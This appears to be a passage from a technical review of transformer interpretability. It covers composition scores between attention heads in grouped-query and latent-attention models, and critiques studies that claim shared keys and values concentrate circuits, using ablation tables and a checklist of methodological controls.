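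The scores run from 0 to 1, but a score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one. Wang shows that C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the directions the reader reads and those the writer writes, with more weight on directions that have large singular values. If two heads of width 64 have equal singular values, and the reader reads exactly the subspace the writer writes to, their score is only √(1/64) = 0.125.

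If one head's subspace is instead rotated at random, the mean of C² is exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values. This corresponds to a score of 0.036 in GPT-2 small, where d = 768, and 0.016 in a model with a residual width of 4,096. A score of 0.1 can therefore be high, and scores from models of different widths need different baselines.

The post *formalizing composition* describes a tighter denominator proposed by Nick Turner and Jack Strand. It multiplies the two matrices' singular values pairwise in order of size, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. The perfectly matched heads above then score 1, but the chance level depends on the singular values of each pair. The original denominator is more convenient for screening many pairs, and the tighter one for measuring how close a particular pair comes to the best possible match.

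### Readers that share keys and values

In a GQA model, let the reader use KV head g and the writer use KV head g′ in its own layer. The three products are then

K-composition: (W_Q^r)^T (W_K^g W_O^w) W_V^g′

Q-composition: (W_K^g)^T (W_Q^r W_O^w) W_V^g′

V-composition: W_O^r (W_V^g W_O^w) W_V^g′

The d_h × d_h matrix in brackets is the core of the link, and it combines the writer's output projection with the reader's input projection. For a given writer, all readers in a group share the same cores for K- and V-composition, but each has its own core for Q-composition. Two layers with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads each have 1,024 pairs of heads between them, so there are 1,024 cores for Q-composition but only 256 each for K- and V-composition.

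If the core for K-composition is zero, the writer cannot directly affect any sibling's keys. If it is not zero, the siblings' scores can still differ. Suppose keys have two coordinates and the writer affects only the first. A sibling whose queries use only the first coordinate can score high, while one whose queries use only the second scores zero.

High K scores for two siblings are therefore partly the same fact counted twice, and the weights determine how far. Let Ĝ be R^T R divided by its trace, where R is the reader's matrix in the numerator, and let Ĥ be W_OV^w (W_OV^w)^T divided by its trace. Under random rotations, Wang gives the variance of a squared score as

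Var(C²) = 2 (tr Ĝ² − 1/d)(tr Ĥ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

Replacing Ĝ² with Ĝ_1Ĝ_2 gives the covariance of two readers' squared scores for the same writer. Their correlation, derived here, is

(tr Ĝ_1Ĝ_2 − 1/d) / √((tr Ĝ_1² − 1/d)(tr Ĝ_2² − 1/d))

The correlation is near zero for two MHA heads with unrelated read subspaces, and exactly one for siblings whose queries weight all key directions equally. An intermediate case is a pair of siblings of width 128 in a stream of width 4,096, with orthonormal key directions. If one sibling puts 80% of its squared weight evenly on half of the key directions, and the other puts 80% evenly on the other half, the correlation is still 0.46.

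Positive correlation between siblings makes the number of false positives in a significance test more variable without changing its average. At a false-positive rate of 2%, 1,024 pairs produce about 20 false positives on average. The standard deviation is 4.5 if the pairs are independent, but 9 if groups of four siblings always pass or fail together, in which case 35 false positives would not be very surprising. A test should treat the group as a cluster, applying each random rotation to all siblings at once and counting a writer and a group as one comparison.

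In a graph that links pairs of heads with high scores, siblings tend to be linked to the same writers, so a community-detection algorithm will tend to group them together. Finding four siblings in one community is therefore weak evidence that they work on the same task.

### A score for the whole group

A group score for K-composition follows from stacking the QK matrices of the siblings on top of one another and treating the stack as one reader. The squared norm of a stack is the sum of the squared norms of its parts, so

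C_g² = Σ_h n_h² C_h² / Σ_h n_h², with n_h = ‖W_QK^h‖

where h runs over the siblings. The squared group score is the average of the siblings' squared scores, weighted by the squared norms of their matrices. If two siblings have scores of 0.30 and 0.10 and norms of 1 and 3,

C_g² = (1 × 0.09 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.018

and the group score is 0.134. The plain average would be 0.20, but the weaker link belongs to the head with the larger matrix. The chance level for C_g² is still 1/d, because it does not depend on the reader's shape or singular values. Stacking the siblings' OV matrices gives the group score for V-composition in the same way.

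The group score costs little more to compute than a single head's. With X = W_K^g W_O^w, the squared numerator of one sibling's K score is

tr(X^T E_Q^h X E_V), where E_Q^h = W_Q^h (W_Q^h)^T and E_V = W_V^g′ (W_V^g′)^T

For the group, we replace E_Q^h with the sum over all siblings. Every matrix in the trace has only d_h rows and columns. Wang uses this kind of factoring for MHA, where it reduces the computation for each pair by a factor of 1,024 in a model with d = 4,096 and d_h = 128.

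The group score suits claims about the shared vector, such as that a writer can reach a KV head's keys, and it is the score to compare with the result of patching the shared key. Significance tests should also use the group score. A claim about a particular query head needs that head's own score, and Q-composition must always be measured for individual heads. When siblings differ as much as in the example, an analyst should report both kinds of score, because the group score there is only 0.134 even though one sibling scores 0.30. The weights n_h² are norms of QK circuits so, as before, they don't measure importance.

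### The offset at which to compute a score

With RoPE, the reader's QK matrix depends on the offset D, and so do the K and Q scores:

C_K(D) = ‖(W_Q^r)^T R_D W_K^g W_OV^w‖ / (‖(W_Q^r)^T R_D W_K^g‖ ‖W_OV^w‖)

The core W_K^g W_O^w is the same at every offset, but the part of it that the queries match changes. In the factored formula, R_D^T E_Q^h R_D replaces E_Q^h. V scores do not depend on the offset.

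The head with two coordinates that RoPE rotates by 45 degrees per token shows how the K score changes with offset. Suppose its key map has orthonormal rows, its queries use only the first coordinate, and the writer affects only the first key coordinate. The K score is then 1 at offset 0, 0.71 one token back, 0 two tokens back and 1 again four tokens back. Four tokens back, the writer's output lowers the attention score where it would have raised it at offset 0, but the K score is the same in both cases because it is a norm and has no sign.

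The relevant offset is the distance over which the reader attends. In an induction circuit, this is the induction head's distance, which varies with the text. The previous-token head's own distance doesn't enter the score, because its OV circuit contains no rotation. Wang identifies induction heads using blocks of 128 random tokens, with each block appearing twice in a row. The head then attends 127 tokens back, so the K score for this test is C_K(−127). For ordinary text, one would compute the score over a range of distances and report how it varies. If the reader attends to the previous token, the offset is −1.

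### Scores for latent attention

In MLA, everything a writer contributes to the content keys and values of a later layer first passes through W_DKV. Folding the gains of the latent's normalisation into the up-projections, as before, one can first ask whether the writer reaches the KV latent at all:

C_latent = ‖W_DKV W_OV^w‖ / (‖W_DKV‖ ‖W_OV^w‖)

At the widths of DeepSeek-V3, the chance level is √(1/7,168) = 0.012. If the down-projection has equal singular values and the writer writes only to directions that it reads, the score is √(1/512) = 0.044. The full set of scores for one writer is:

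| Score | Reader's matrix | Number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| KV latent | W_DKV | 1 |
| K, content part | W_QK^r | 1 per head |
| V | W_OV^r | 1 per head |
| Rotary key | W_KR | 1 |
| K, rotary part | W_DQ^T (W_QR^r)^T R_D W_KR | 1 per head and offset |
| Query latent | W_DQ | 1 |
| Q, content part | (W_QK^r)^T | 1 per head |
| Q, rotary part | Transpose of the matrix for K, rotary part | 1 per head and offset |

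K- and V-composition share their first step. Their products contain W_UK^r (W_DKV W_O^w) and W_UV^r (W_DKV W_O^w), and the matrix in brackets is the same in both. Suppose a latent has two coordinates, the down-projection has orthonormal rows, and the writer affects only the first coordinate. Two heads can then have opposite scores:

| | Latent score | K score, content part | V score |
|---|---|---|---|
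| Head A: keys from coordinate 1, values from coordinate 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Head B: keys from coordinate 2, values from coordinate 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

A high latent score can mean that the writer changes where head A attends or what head B copies, and only the scores after the up-projections distinguish these cases. In GQA, the separate cores W_K^g W_O^w and W_V^g W_O^w already distinguish them for the group. A latent score of zero is more informative because it rules out direct V-composition, and K-composition through the content part, for all heads of the layer.

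The rotary key needs its own score because it bypasses the latent. The score for W_KR alone depends on how the weights divide scale between the rotary keys and queries, so it is only a first check. Scores that include each head's rotary query map don't have this problem. The weights alone are not enough to combine the content and rotary scores into a single K score, because the balance between them depends on the size of each token's latent.

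All readers of an MLA layer share a first step, so their scores are also correlated, but less than GQA siblings' scores are. The correlation formula gives 0.24 for random key up-projections with DeepSeek-V3's widths and equal singular values throughout. In a significance test, the whole layer is therefore one cluster.

### A map of every pair

Wang computed composition scores for all eligible pairs of heads in seven models, namely three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The map also covers single neurons of the MLP layers and the embedding matrices. Each score has a z-value, its distance from the chance level in standard deviations. The table gives the share of head pairs at least two standard deviations above and below chance:

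| Model | K, above / below | Q, above / below | V, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70 to 89% of each model's pairs are this far above or below chance. In two Pythia models with public training checkpoints, the high K and Q scores appeared within the first thousand steps, and most of the low scores appeared later.

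These percentages show that training orients heads relative to one another, but most of the pairs they count may not be strongly connected. For one pair in GPT-2 small, Wang reports that completely orthogonal subspaces would have z = −36, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the squared score expected by chance, and z = 2 means a squared score only 6% above chance. The pair's actual z of 15.7 corresponds to an unsquared score about 20% above chance. Wang therefore selects connections by a stricter standard, which compares each score with typical scores of the same kind at the same distance between layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates pass.

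An algorithm for finding communities divided the resulting graph into five. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five heads that behave most like induction heads. To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Replacing each head's attention-weighted value with its average removed 94.7% of this advantage. The experiment on other models gave less clear results:

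| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads removed | Whole community removed | Random heads, same number per layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
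| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The contrast with random heads is clear in GPT-2 small and medium. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads does about as much damage as removing a community, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community holds 443 of 1,024 heads. Half of the heads in its layer-matched comparison come from the community itself, so only the other half is a proper control. The experiment also tests whole communities, so it can't confirm any single connection.

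All seven models use MHA, so the map is untested on models that share keys and values. It also computes the K and Q scores of the Pythia models from the plain product of query and key maps, although these models use RoPE. Those scores hold for offset zero, where a head attends to its own position, and the shares could differ at other distances, though RoPE does not affect the V scores.

Wang also pools the weights of all heads to find directions of the residual stream that many of them use, and selects two that carry mainly positional information. Deleting these two directions from the 4,096 of Pythia-6.9B removed 89.5% of the copying advantage, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which is severe general damage. In GPT-2 small, the figures were 92.3% and 1.6 nats, so the effect there is more specific to copying. The pooling counts each weight matrix equally. In a GQA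 model with repeated matrices, it would count each shared key map m times, so it is better to count every stored matrix once.

### Overlap without weighting by strength

Composition scores favour directions with large singular values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* argues that a few dominant directions can therefore hide how far two subspaces overlap as a whole. The projection kernel instead adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles between the writer's write subspace and the reader's read subspace:

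PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

The kernel is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and d_h for identical ones. For random subspaces the average is d_h²/d, or 5.3 out of 64 in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The kernel is a rescaled, squared composition score for two projection matrices, which weight all directions within their subspaces equally.

The two measures rank the full set of pairs of heads in GPT-2 small similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Analysts usually look only at the top-ranked pairs, so which pairs they examine depends largely on the measure they use.

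One test compared the rankings with heads that earlier studies had tied to the indirect-object task. The numbers summarise precision and recall, and a higher value means that more of these heads are near the top:

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (MHA) | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M (MHA) | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (GQA) | 0.251 | 0.190 |

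The projection kernel did better on average in all three models, though not for V-composition in the Qwen2 model. The test covers only one task, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* acknowledges that composition scores may detect connections that these labels leave out.

There is also an argument for weighting by strength. Wang points out that a key direction the head's queries never match has no effect on attention. The QK matrix gives such a direction no weight, but a measure based on the key map alone, such as the projection kernel for keys, counts it fully. The projection kernel measures how much of the writer's output could enter the keys, while the composition score also accounts for how strongly the queries respond.

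In GQA, the projection kernels for keys and values use only weights that the reading head shares with its siblings, so all siblings have exactly the same score. Between two layers of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct there are 14 × 14 = 196 pairs of heads but only 14 × 2 = 28 distinct kernels for keys. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* leaves this model out of its search for hub heads because of the many ties, and warns that the method may not carry over directly to GQA, MQA or MLA. The ties also complicate the comparison in the table, since the kernel for keys cannot rank a labelled head above its six siblings. It is better to treat the scores for keys and values as properties of the group.

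For MLA, one can measure the overlap between the writer's 128-dimensional write subspace and the 512 dimensions that the KV latent reads. Random subspaces overlap by 128 × 512 / 7,168 = 9.1 on average, out of a maximum of 128. The advantage of this measure over the latent score is that it stays the same under any invertible change of the latent's basis.

### Possible channels and actual traffic

All these scores describe what the weights make possible. On a given text, the writer may be inactive, or the reader may attend to positions where the writer added nothing useful. A writer that adds the same vector at every position can have a high K score, but without RoPE it shifts all of a query's attention scores equally and leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

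To measure what passes through a channel, an analyst can record the writer's output o_j and compute its contribution to the reader's attention score:

(W_Q^r x_i)^T R_(j−i) W_K^g o_j / √d_h

One folds the gains of the normalisation before the layer into the maps and divides by its recorded scale factors at both positions. As with projected features, one can reuse W_K^g o_j for all siblings and, in MLA, W_DKV o_j for all heads of the layer. If the contributions differ between positions that compete for attention, patching the path from writer to reader tests whether the prediction depends on the link. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) tests this dependence in a two-layer model, using targeted ablations to identify which kinds of composition the model relies on.

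Ablating single heads can miss a channel that the model uses. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4, a previous-token head, has the highest K score into each of the five induction heads. Wang found that removing it alone reduced the copying advantage by 1.9%, removing the other 24 non-induction heads in its community reduced it by 13.5%, and removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%. Other heads apparently make up for most of the loss when only head 11 is missing, so an analyst who tested only that head would have dismissed a connection correctly identified from the weights.

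Even a score of zero rules out only the direct link, because an MLP layer or a third head can read the writer's output and pass it on in directions that the reader does read.

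## Judging the claim that sharing concentrates circuits in fewer places

One KV head serves several query heads, so the number of heads an analyst must remove to break a circuit depends on whether they are query heads or KV heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) uses such counts to argue that sharing keys and values concentrates circuits in fewer places and makes models easier to study. If this is right, many current models are better suited to circuit analysis than the older models for which researchers developed it.

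### The evidence from Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction on random tokens, and recall of facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. For each task, he ranked a model's heads, removed them one by one from the top, and counted the removals needed to cause 80% damage. He tested recall on the facts that each model got right, and again on the facts that all three models in its family got right.

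| Model | Query heads and KV heads per layer | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 and 12 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 and 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 and 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 and 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

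Pythia-160M predicted the repeated tokens worse than random guessing would, so its induction figure does not describe a working circuit.

Venkatesh attributes the concentration to a bottleneck that MHA lacks, since removing one KV head disables its whole group. He reports that the same heads dominate on both sets of facts in the Qwen models, while the leading heads change in the two larger Pythia models. He concludes that attention design is a better predictor of circuit concentration than model size, and that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume. He also expects a safety monitor built on a GQA circuit to behave more consistently across inputs.

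A concentrated circuit would let an analyst study one component closely instead of dozens superficially. But removing a component can break a task even if the model performs that task elsewhere.

### One ablation in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven query heads

Venkatesh calls the removed unit a "head" and links to no code, but his results indicate what it was. These are the five heads with the largest effects on the indirect-object task in each Qwen model, in his order:

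| Model | Layer | Heads | Query heads per KV head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7 |

With contiguous numbering, the five heads in each row are siblings, listed in ascending order. If the heads had separate scores in random order, ascending order would occur once in 120 times for one model and about once in 1.7 million times for all three. Tied scores explain it better, because a sorting program typically leaves tied entries in their original order. Siblings would tie if ablating each head actually zeroed the values of the KV head they share. (The list for the 7B model starts at head 1 instead of head 0, so rounding may have broken some ties.) Venkatesh's appendix supports this reading by attributing the pattern to one KV-head ablation removing a whole row of query heads.

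One ablation therefore disables one query head in Pythia but six or seven in Qwen2.5. In the 0.5B and 1.5B models that is half of a layer's attention, and in the 7B model a quarter. Converting the counts for the two models of similar size gives:

| Query heads disabled at 80% damage | Pythia-1.4B (384 in total) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (336 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2 | 6 |
| Induction | 22 | 12 to 36 |
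| Shared facts | 50 | 6 |

The range for induction depends on Venkatesh having used the same unit there. The sixth ablation crossed the threshold, so it must have removed a KV head that the first five had not. The six ablations therefore removed between two and six KV heads.

By this count, the advantage of GQA disappears for indirect objects and becomes uncertain for induction. The advantage does not necessarily reverse, because one of the six siblings may cause most of the damage alone. The gap on facts remains large, at under 2% of the query heads compared with 13%.

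### A circuit for facts or damage to everything

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the ablation that destroys factual recall is in layer 0. Every later layer reads what the first layer writes, so losing much of its attention could harm the model on any text. Venkatesh's results offer some support for this. In the 1.5B model, head 6 of layer 0 is the top head for both indirect objects and facts, two tasks with little in common. In the 7B model, the top heads for the two tasks are heads 1 and 0 of layer 0, which share a KV head.

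Some heads seem to matter whatever the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks it examines. One of them is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token regardless of that token's content.

A small MHA model shows how easily an analyst can confuse general damage with a circuit. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories and on retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. Four of the 16 heads in layer 0 did most of the retrieval:

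| Heads removed from layer 0 | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four retrieval heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing the four heads has almost the same effect on retrieval as removing the whole layer, but the loss on ordinary text shows that only removing the whole layer severely damages the model in general. Another study of MHA heads, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026), removed random sets of five heads from layer 0 of OLMo 1B. This raised the loss on an induction task by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69 between sets, so removing even randomly chosen first-layer heads can do considerable harm.

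In Venkatesh's controls, removing a randomly chosen head from a middle layer did not hurt performance on indirect objects, and ablations in other layers of the 1.5B model improved its recall of facts. These controls show that not every ablation causes the damage, but they can't show that the damage is specific to the task, since none of them affects layer 0. He does not report the model's loss on ordinary text. His measure for indirect objects also doesn't distinguish damage to the circuit from damage to the whole model. It is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, so a model too damaged to favour either name scores zero, which counts as 100% damage.

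First-layer damage does not explain all the results. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ablation that reverses the model's preference between the names is in layer 23, the last layer, so it can affect the output only directly or through the final MLP block. This is better evidence for a concentrated circuit, although the ablation still covers seven query heads. The induction heads of the 1.5B model are also well above the first layer, mostly in layers 14 to 20. But the induction scores that Venkatesh plots measure only where a head attends, so a vital first-layer head with a different attention pattern would rank low. If the first-layer KV head is vital to everything, removing it should also destroy induction, in one step instead of six.

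Two conflicts within the paper limit how far its numbers can be trusted. In one, the text attributes a drop in factual accuracy of 97.2% for the 1.5B model and 92.8% for the 7B model to removing a single KV head in layer 0. According to the caption of the table with the same figures, they come from removing all the heads in that layer. The two descriptions can both be right only if the layer's other KV heads make no measurable difference. This would have to hold for the 0.5B model too, where both give a drop of 36.4%. It is safer to conclude that the larger models lose most of their factual recall without attention in layer 0.

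The other conflict concerns a sudden change with scale, which Venkatesh calls a phase transition. In the text, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight ablations to lose its facts, while the larger models need one. His table gives one ablation for all three models. If the table is right, the number of ablations shows no transition, and the remaining evidence is that the top head moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

### Differences in facts and training

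Venkatesh also tested the two families differently, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer. All three Pythia models got 84 of the facts right, and all three Qwen2.5 models got 230 right. The 50 ablations for Pythia-1.4B and the single one for Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore come from different facts in different formats.

These fact sets also affect the claim that GQA circuits are more stable. The shared facts make up 70 to 86% of the facts that each Qwen model knows, so its two tests are largely the same. For the two larger Pythia models, they make up only 32% and 24%. In Pythia-160M, where they make up 92%, the number of ablations is 135 in both tests. This overlap may largely explain why the Qwen circuits appear stable. A fair test would give both families an easy set and a hard set that have no facts in common.

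Pythia-6.9B is the clearest exception to the general pattern. On the 357 facts it recalls correctly, four ablations are enough. Together they disable four query heads, fewer than the seven that a single ablation disables in Qwen2.5-7B. An MHA model can evidently depend on very few heads for facts, at least on some sets of prompts.

Venkatesh concedes that he cannot separate the effect of attention design from that of training, since the model families differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. He considers GQA the simplest explanation and calls for matched models to test it. The families also differ in the order of computation within a layer. Pythia computes attention and the MLP block from the same input, while Qwen2.5 computes attention first and passes its result to the MLP block. Damage to the first attention layer therefore affects the first MLP block in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia.

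### Small circuits without sharing, spread-out ones with it

If sharing were the main cause of concentration, MHA models should have large circuits and GQA models small ones. Other studies find exceptions to both predictions.

Xu searched MHA models for heads with the attention pattern of an induction head, then removed these heads together. The table shows how often each model correctly completed a repeated random pair:

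| Model | Induction heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 1.0% | 0.05% |

In Pythia-410M, removing three heads had already cut accuracy by 77%. That is far fewer than the 22 and 28 ablations that Venkatesh reports for larger Pythia models. However, the two measures differ, because a small change in the logits can make a right answer wrong while barely changing the average loss. The starting accuracies are also low, and one percent of 2,000 sequences is only 20 correct answers. Even so, the results suggest that much of the apparent size of an induction circuit depends on how researchers select the heads and measure the effect of removing them.

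The studies disagree most directly about Pythia-160M. Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in it, whereas Xu found one that depends on two heads, one of them in layer 8. Venkatesh's map of the model's attention scores also has a single dominant head in layer 8. This may be the same head, in which case the circuit was visible in his attention scores but not in his loss measurements.

On the GQA side, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models whether one number was greater than another. All six use GQA. They patched the output of each query head at the last token and measured how far this restored the right answer, with 1 meaning complete restoration:

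| Model | Query heads per KV head | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads create the "greater than" signal in the Qwen models, while many components contribute to it in Llama and Gemma. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, where the strongest head stands out at least as clearly as in Qwen2.5-7B. The conclusion about Llama therefore rests on the finding that the residual stream in Llama and Gemma already separates true from false comparisons before the candidate head's layer, while in the Qwen models it does so only after that layer.

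The degree of sharing does not predict these results. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, yet Bhardia and colleagues class one as localised and the other as distributed. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B have similar circuits even though one has two query heads per KV head and the other eight. Something the Qwen models have in common, perhaps their training data, seems to matter more on this task.

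In Qwen2.5-3B, the two strongest heads, 5 and 7 of layer 24, share a KV head. Head 5 is the main contributor to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 7 is the main contributor to one that promotes "No". Ablating the whole KV head by zeroing its values would have produced a single large effect at one place, without showing that the group has two outputs with different uses.

Results from work on memory-saving methods can also support either more concentration or less, depending on what one counts. *DuoAttention* (2024) finds that retrieval heads, which need access to the whole text, make up a larger share of heads in GQA models than in MHA models. *PRISM* (2026) puts the shares at about 50% and 25%. Taken literally, this contradicts the idea that sharing concentrates functions, but DuoAttention counts KV heads in the GQA models, and a KV head needs the whole text if any of its query heads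 does. Llama 3 8B has four query heads per KV head. If these are independent, a share of 50% among KV heads requires only 16% among query heads, since 1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50. The number of heads can also fall while the share rises, since half of 8 KV heads is 4 and a quarter of 32 heads is 8.

### Induction heads in a small latent-attention model

For MLA, the evidence comes from one small model, described in *Through the Bottleneck*. The model has 114 million parameters, 24 layers, 8 heads per layer, a residual stream of width 512 and a KV latent of width 128. The researchers trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple children's stories and used such stories for their analysis.

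They found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They argue that an induction head needs coordinated keys and values, which in MLA come from the same latent, so it is more efficient for all induction heads to use one layer's latent. A version of this argument is plausible, because induction heads need keys that encode the preceding token, and that information takes up room in the latent of every layer that has such heads. But they also found that most of the latent's capacity goes unused, which weakens the case that limited room forced the heads into one layer.

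Induction heads can also cluster without a latent. In an MHA model of similar size, with 124 million parameters, Xu found four of the five strongest induction heads in layer 8 and the other in layer 7. The MLA model's induction heads are also not very selective. On average, they place only 19 to 25% of their attention on the tokens an induction head should attend to, while the best previous-token heads place 95 to 97% on theirs. The researchers measured this on 50 story passages and did not ablate the heads, so other layers may also contribute to induction.

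The estimate of unused capacity comes from the down-projection to the latent. On average, 58.8 of its 128 singular values (46%) account for 99% of the matrix's squared size, with a range from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. This measure does not depend on the choice of basis, but as with McCormick's effective ranks, a direction with a small singular value can still matter. The study proposes smaller latents for some layers but has not trained a model with them, so how much capacity the model could lose without harm is unknown.

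To find out what the latent contains, the researchers trained linear probes on it and on the residual stream. At layer 12, the accuracies were:

| Property of the token | KV latent | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech (7 classes) | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Identity | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text (16 ranges) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

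At all eight layers tested, the latent keeps as much information about characters as the probe can find in the residual stream. But the test is easy. Most words in a story do not refer to a character, so a probe that always answered "no" might also score well, and the study does not report what it would score.

*Through the Bottleneck* also concludes that the latent discards position information, though "reduces" would be more accurate. The paper describes the probe's 21.7% accuracy on the latent as barely above chance, but chance is 6.25%, so the probe is right about three and a half times as often as a random guess. Accuracy on the latent exceeds chance by 15.5 points, half the residual stream's margin of 31. Across layers, accuracy on the latent ranges from 13 to 22%, which is at least twice chance.

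Some of the reduction may come from the latent's smaller size, since the probe has 128 numbers as input instead of 512. A probe on a random 128-dimensional projection of the residual stream would show how much loss to expect from size alone. The probe also tests for absolute position in ranges of several tokens, but an induction head needs information about which token came just before, which the study did not test for. The two pathways of the MLA score allow the latent to carry such information about order even if absolute position is hard to read from it.

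In the study's equations, every head has its own rotary key, while in DeepSeek's design all the heads in a layer share one. If the model follows the equations, it has 8 × 16 = 128 rotary key coordinates per layer instead of 16, and so less need to encode position in the latent. The reported cache saving of 81% doesn't show which design the trained model uses, because with keys and values 64 numbers wide, separate rotary keys would save 75% and a shared one 86%.

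The study also calls layer 15 a semantic hub. The researchers added noise to early token embeddings and scored each layer by multiplying the change in its latent by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 scored highest. But they did not test whether restoring a clean latent would recover the prediction. They acknowledge that the method is correlational, so a large change in layer 15 may accompany the error without causing it.

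The researchers also acknowledge that they trained one model with one random seed and had no matched MHA model. Xu's story model suggests how much the seed can affect where heads form. It learned to retrieve the code word in all six training runs, each with a different seed, but the most prominent heads were in layer 0 in one run and in layers 5 to 7 in the others. Finding all induction heads in one layer of one model is therefore weak evidence about MLA in general.

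### Checks for comparing architectures

A reader can test a claim that one attention design concentrates circuits more than another by asking whether the study meets these conditions:

1. **It uses the same unit.** It should report the effects of removing single query heads in every model. Results for KV heads are a useful addition, but only alongside these.
2. **It disables equal numbers of query heads.** If one ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B removes a KV head and its six query heads, the comparison in Pythia should remove six heads too. Since the analyst picks the most damaging KV head in one model, the six heads in the other should also be the most damaging set available, not a random one.
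3. **It compares KV heads with others in the same layer.** Qwen2.5-1.5B has only one other KV head in layer 0 and the 7B model has three, so a study can test them all.
4. **It repeats random controls.** In one of Xu's tests on Pythia-1B, removing nine different random sets of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. A single random set could have supported almost any conclusion.
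5. **It measures ordinary text and unrelated tasks.** An ablation that damages everything has not located a circuit for one task.
6. **It matches the training.** The models should share data, tokenizer, training length and size, and there should be several seeds of each.

Venkatesh's comparison meets none of these conditions in full, but the first five could be met without new models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an analyst could zero the outputs of heads 6 to 11 of layer 0 one at a time, then all together, and do the same for heads 0 to 5. Measuring factual recall, induction and loss on ordinary text each time would show whether one query head accounts for the effect and whether the effect is specific to facts.

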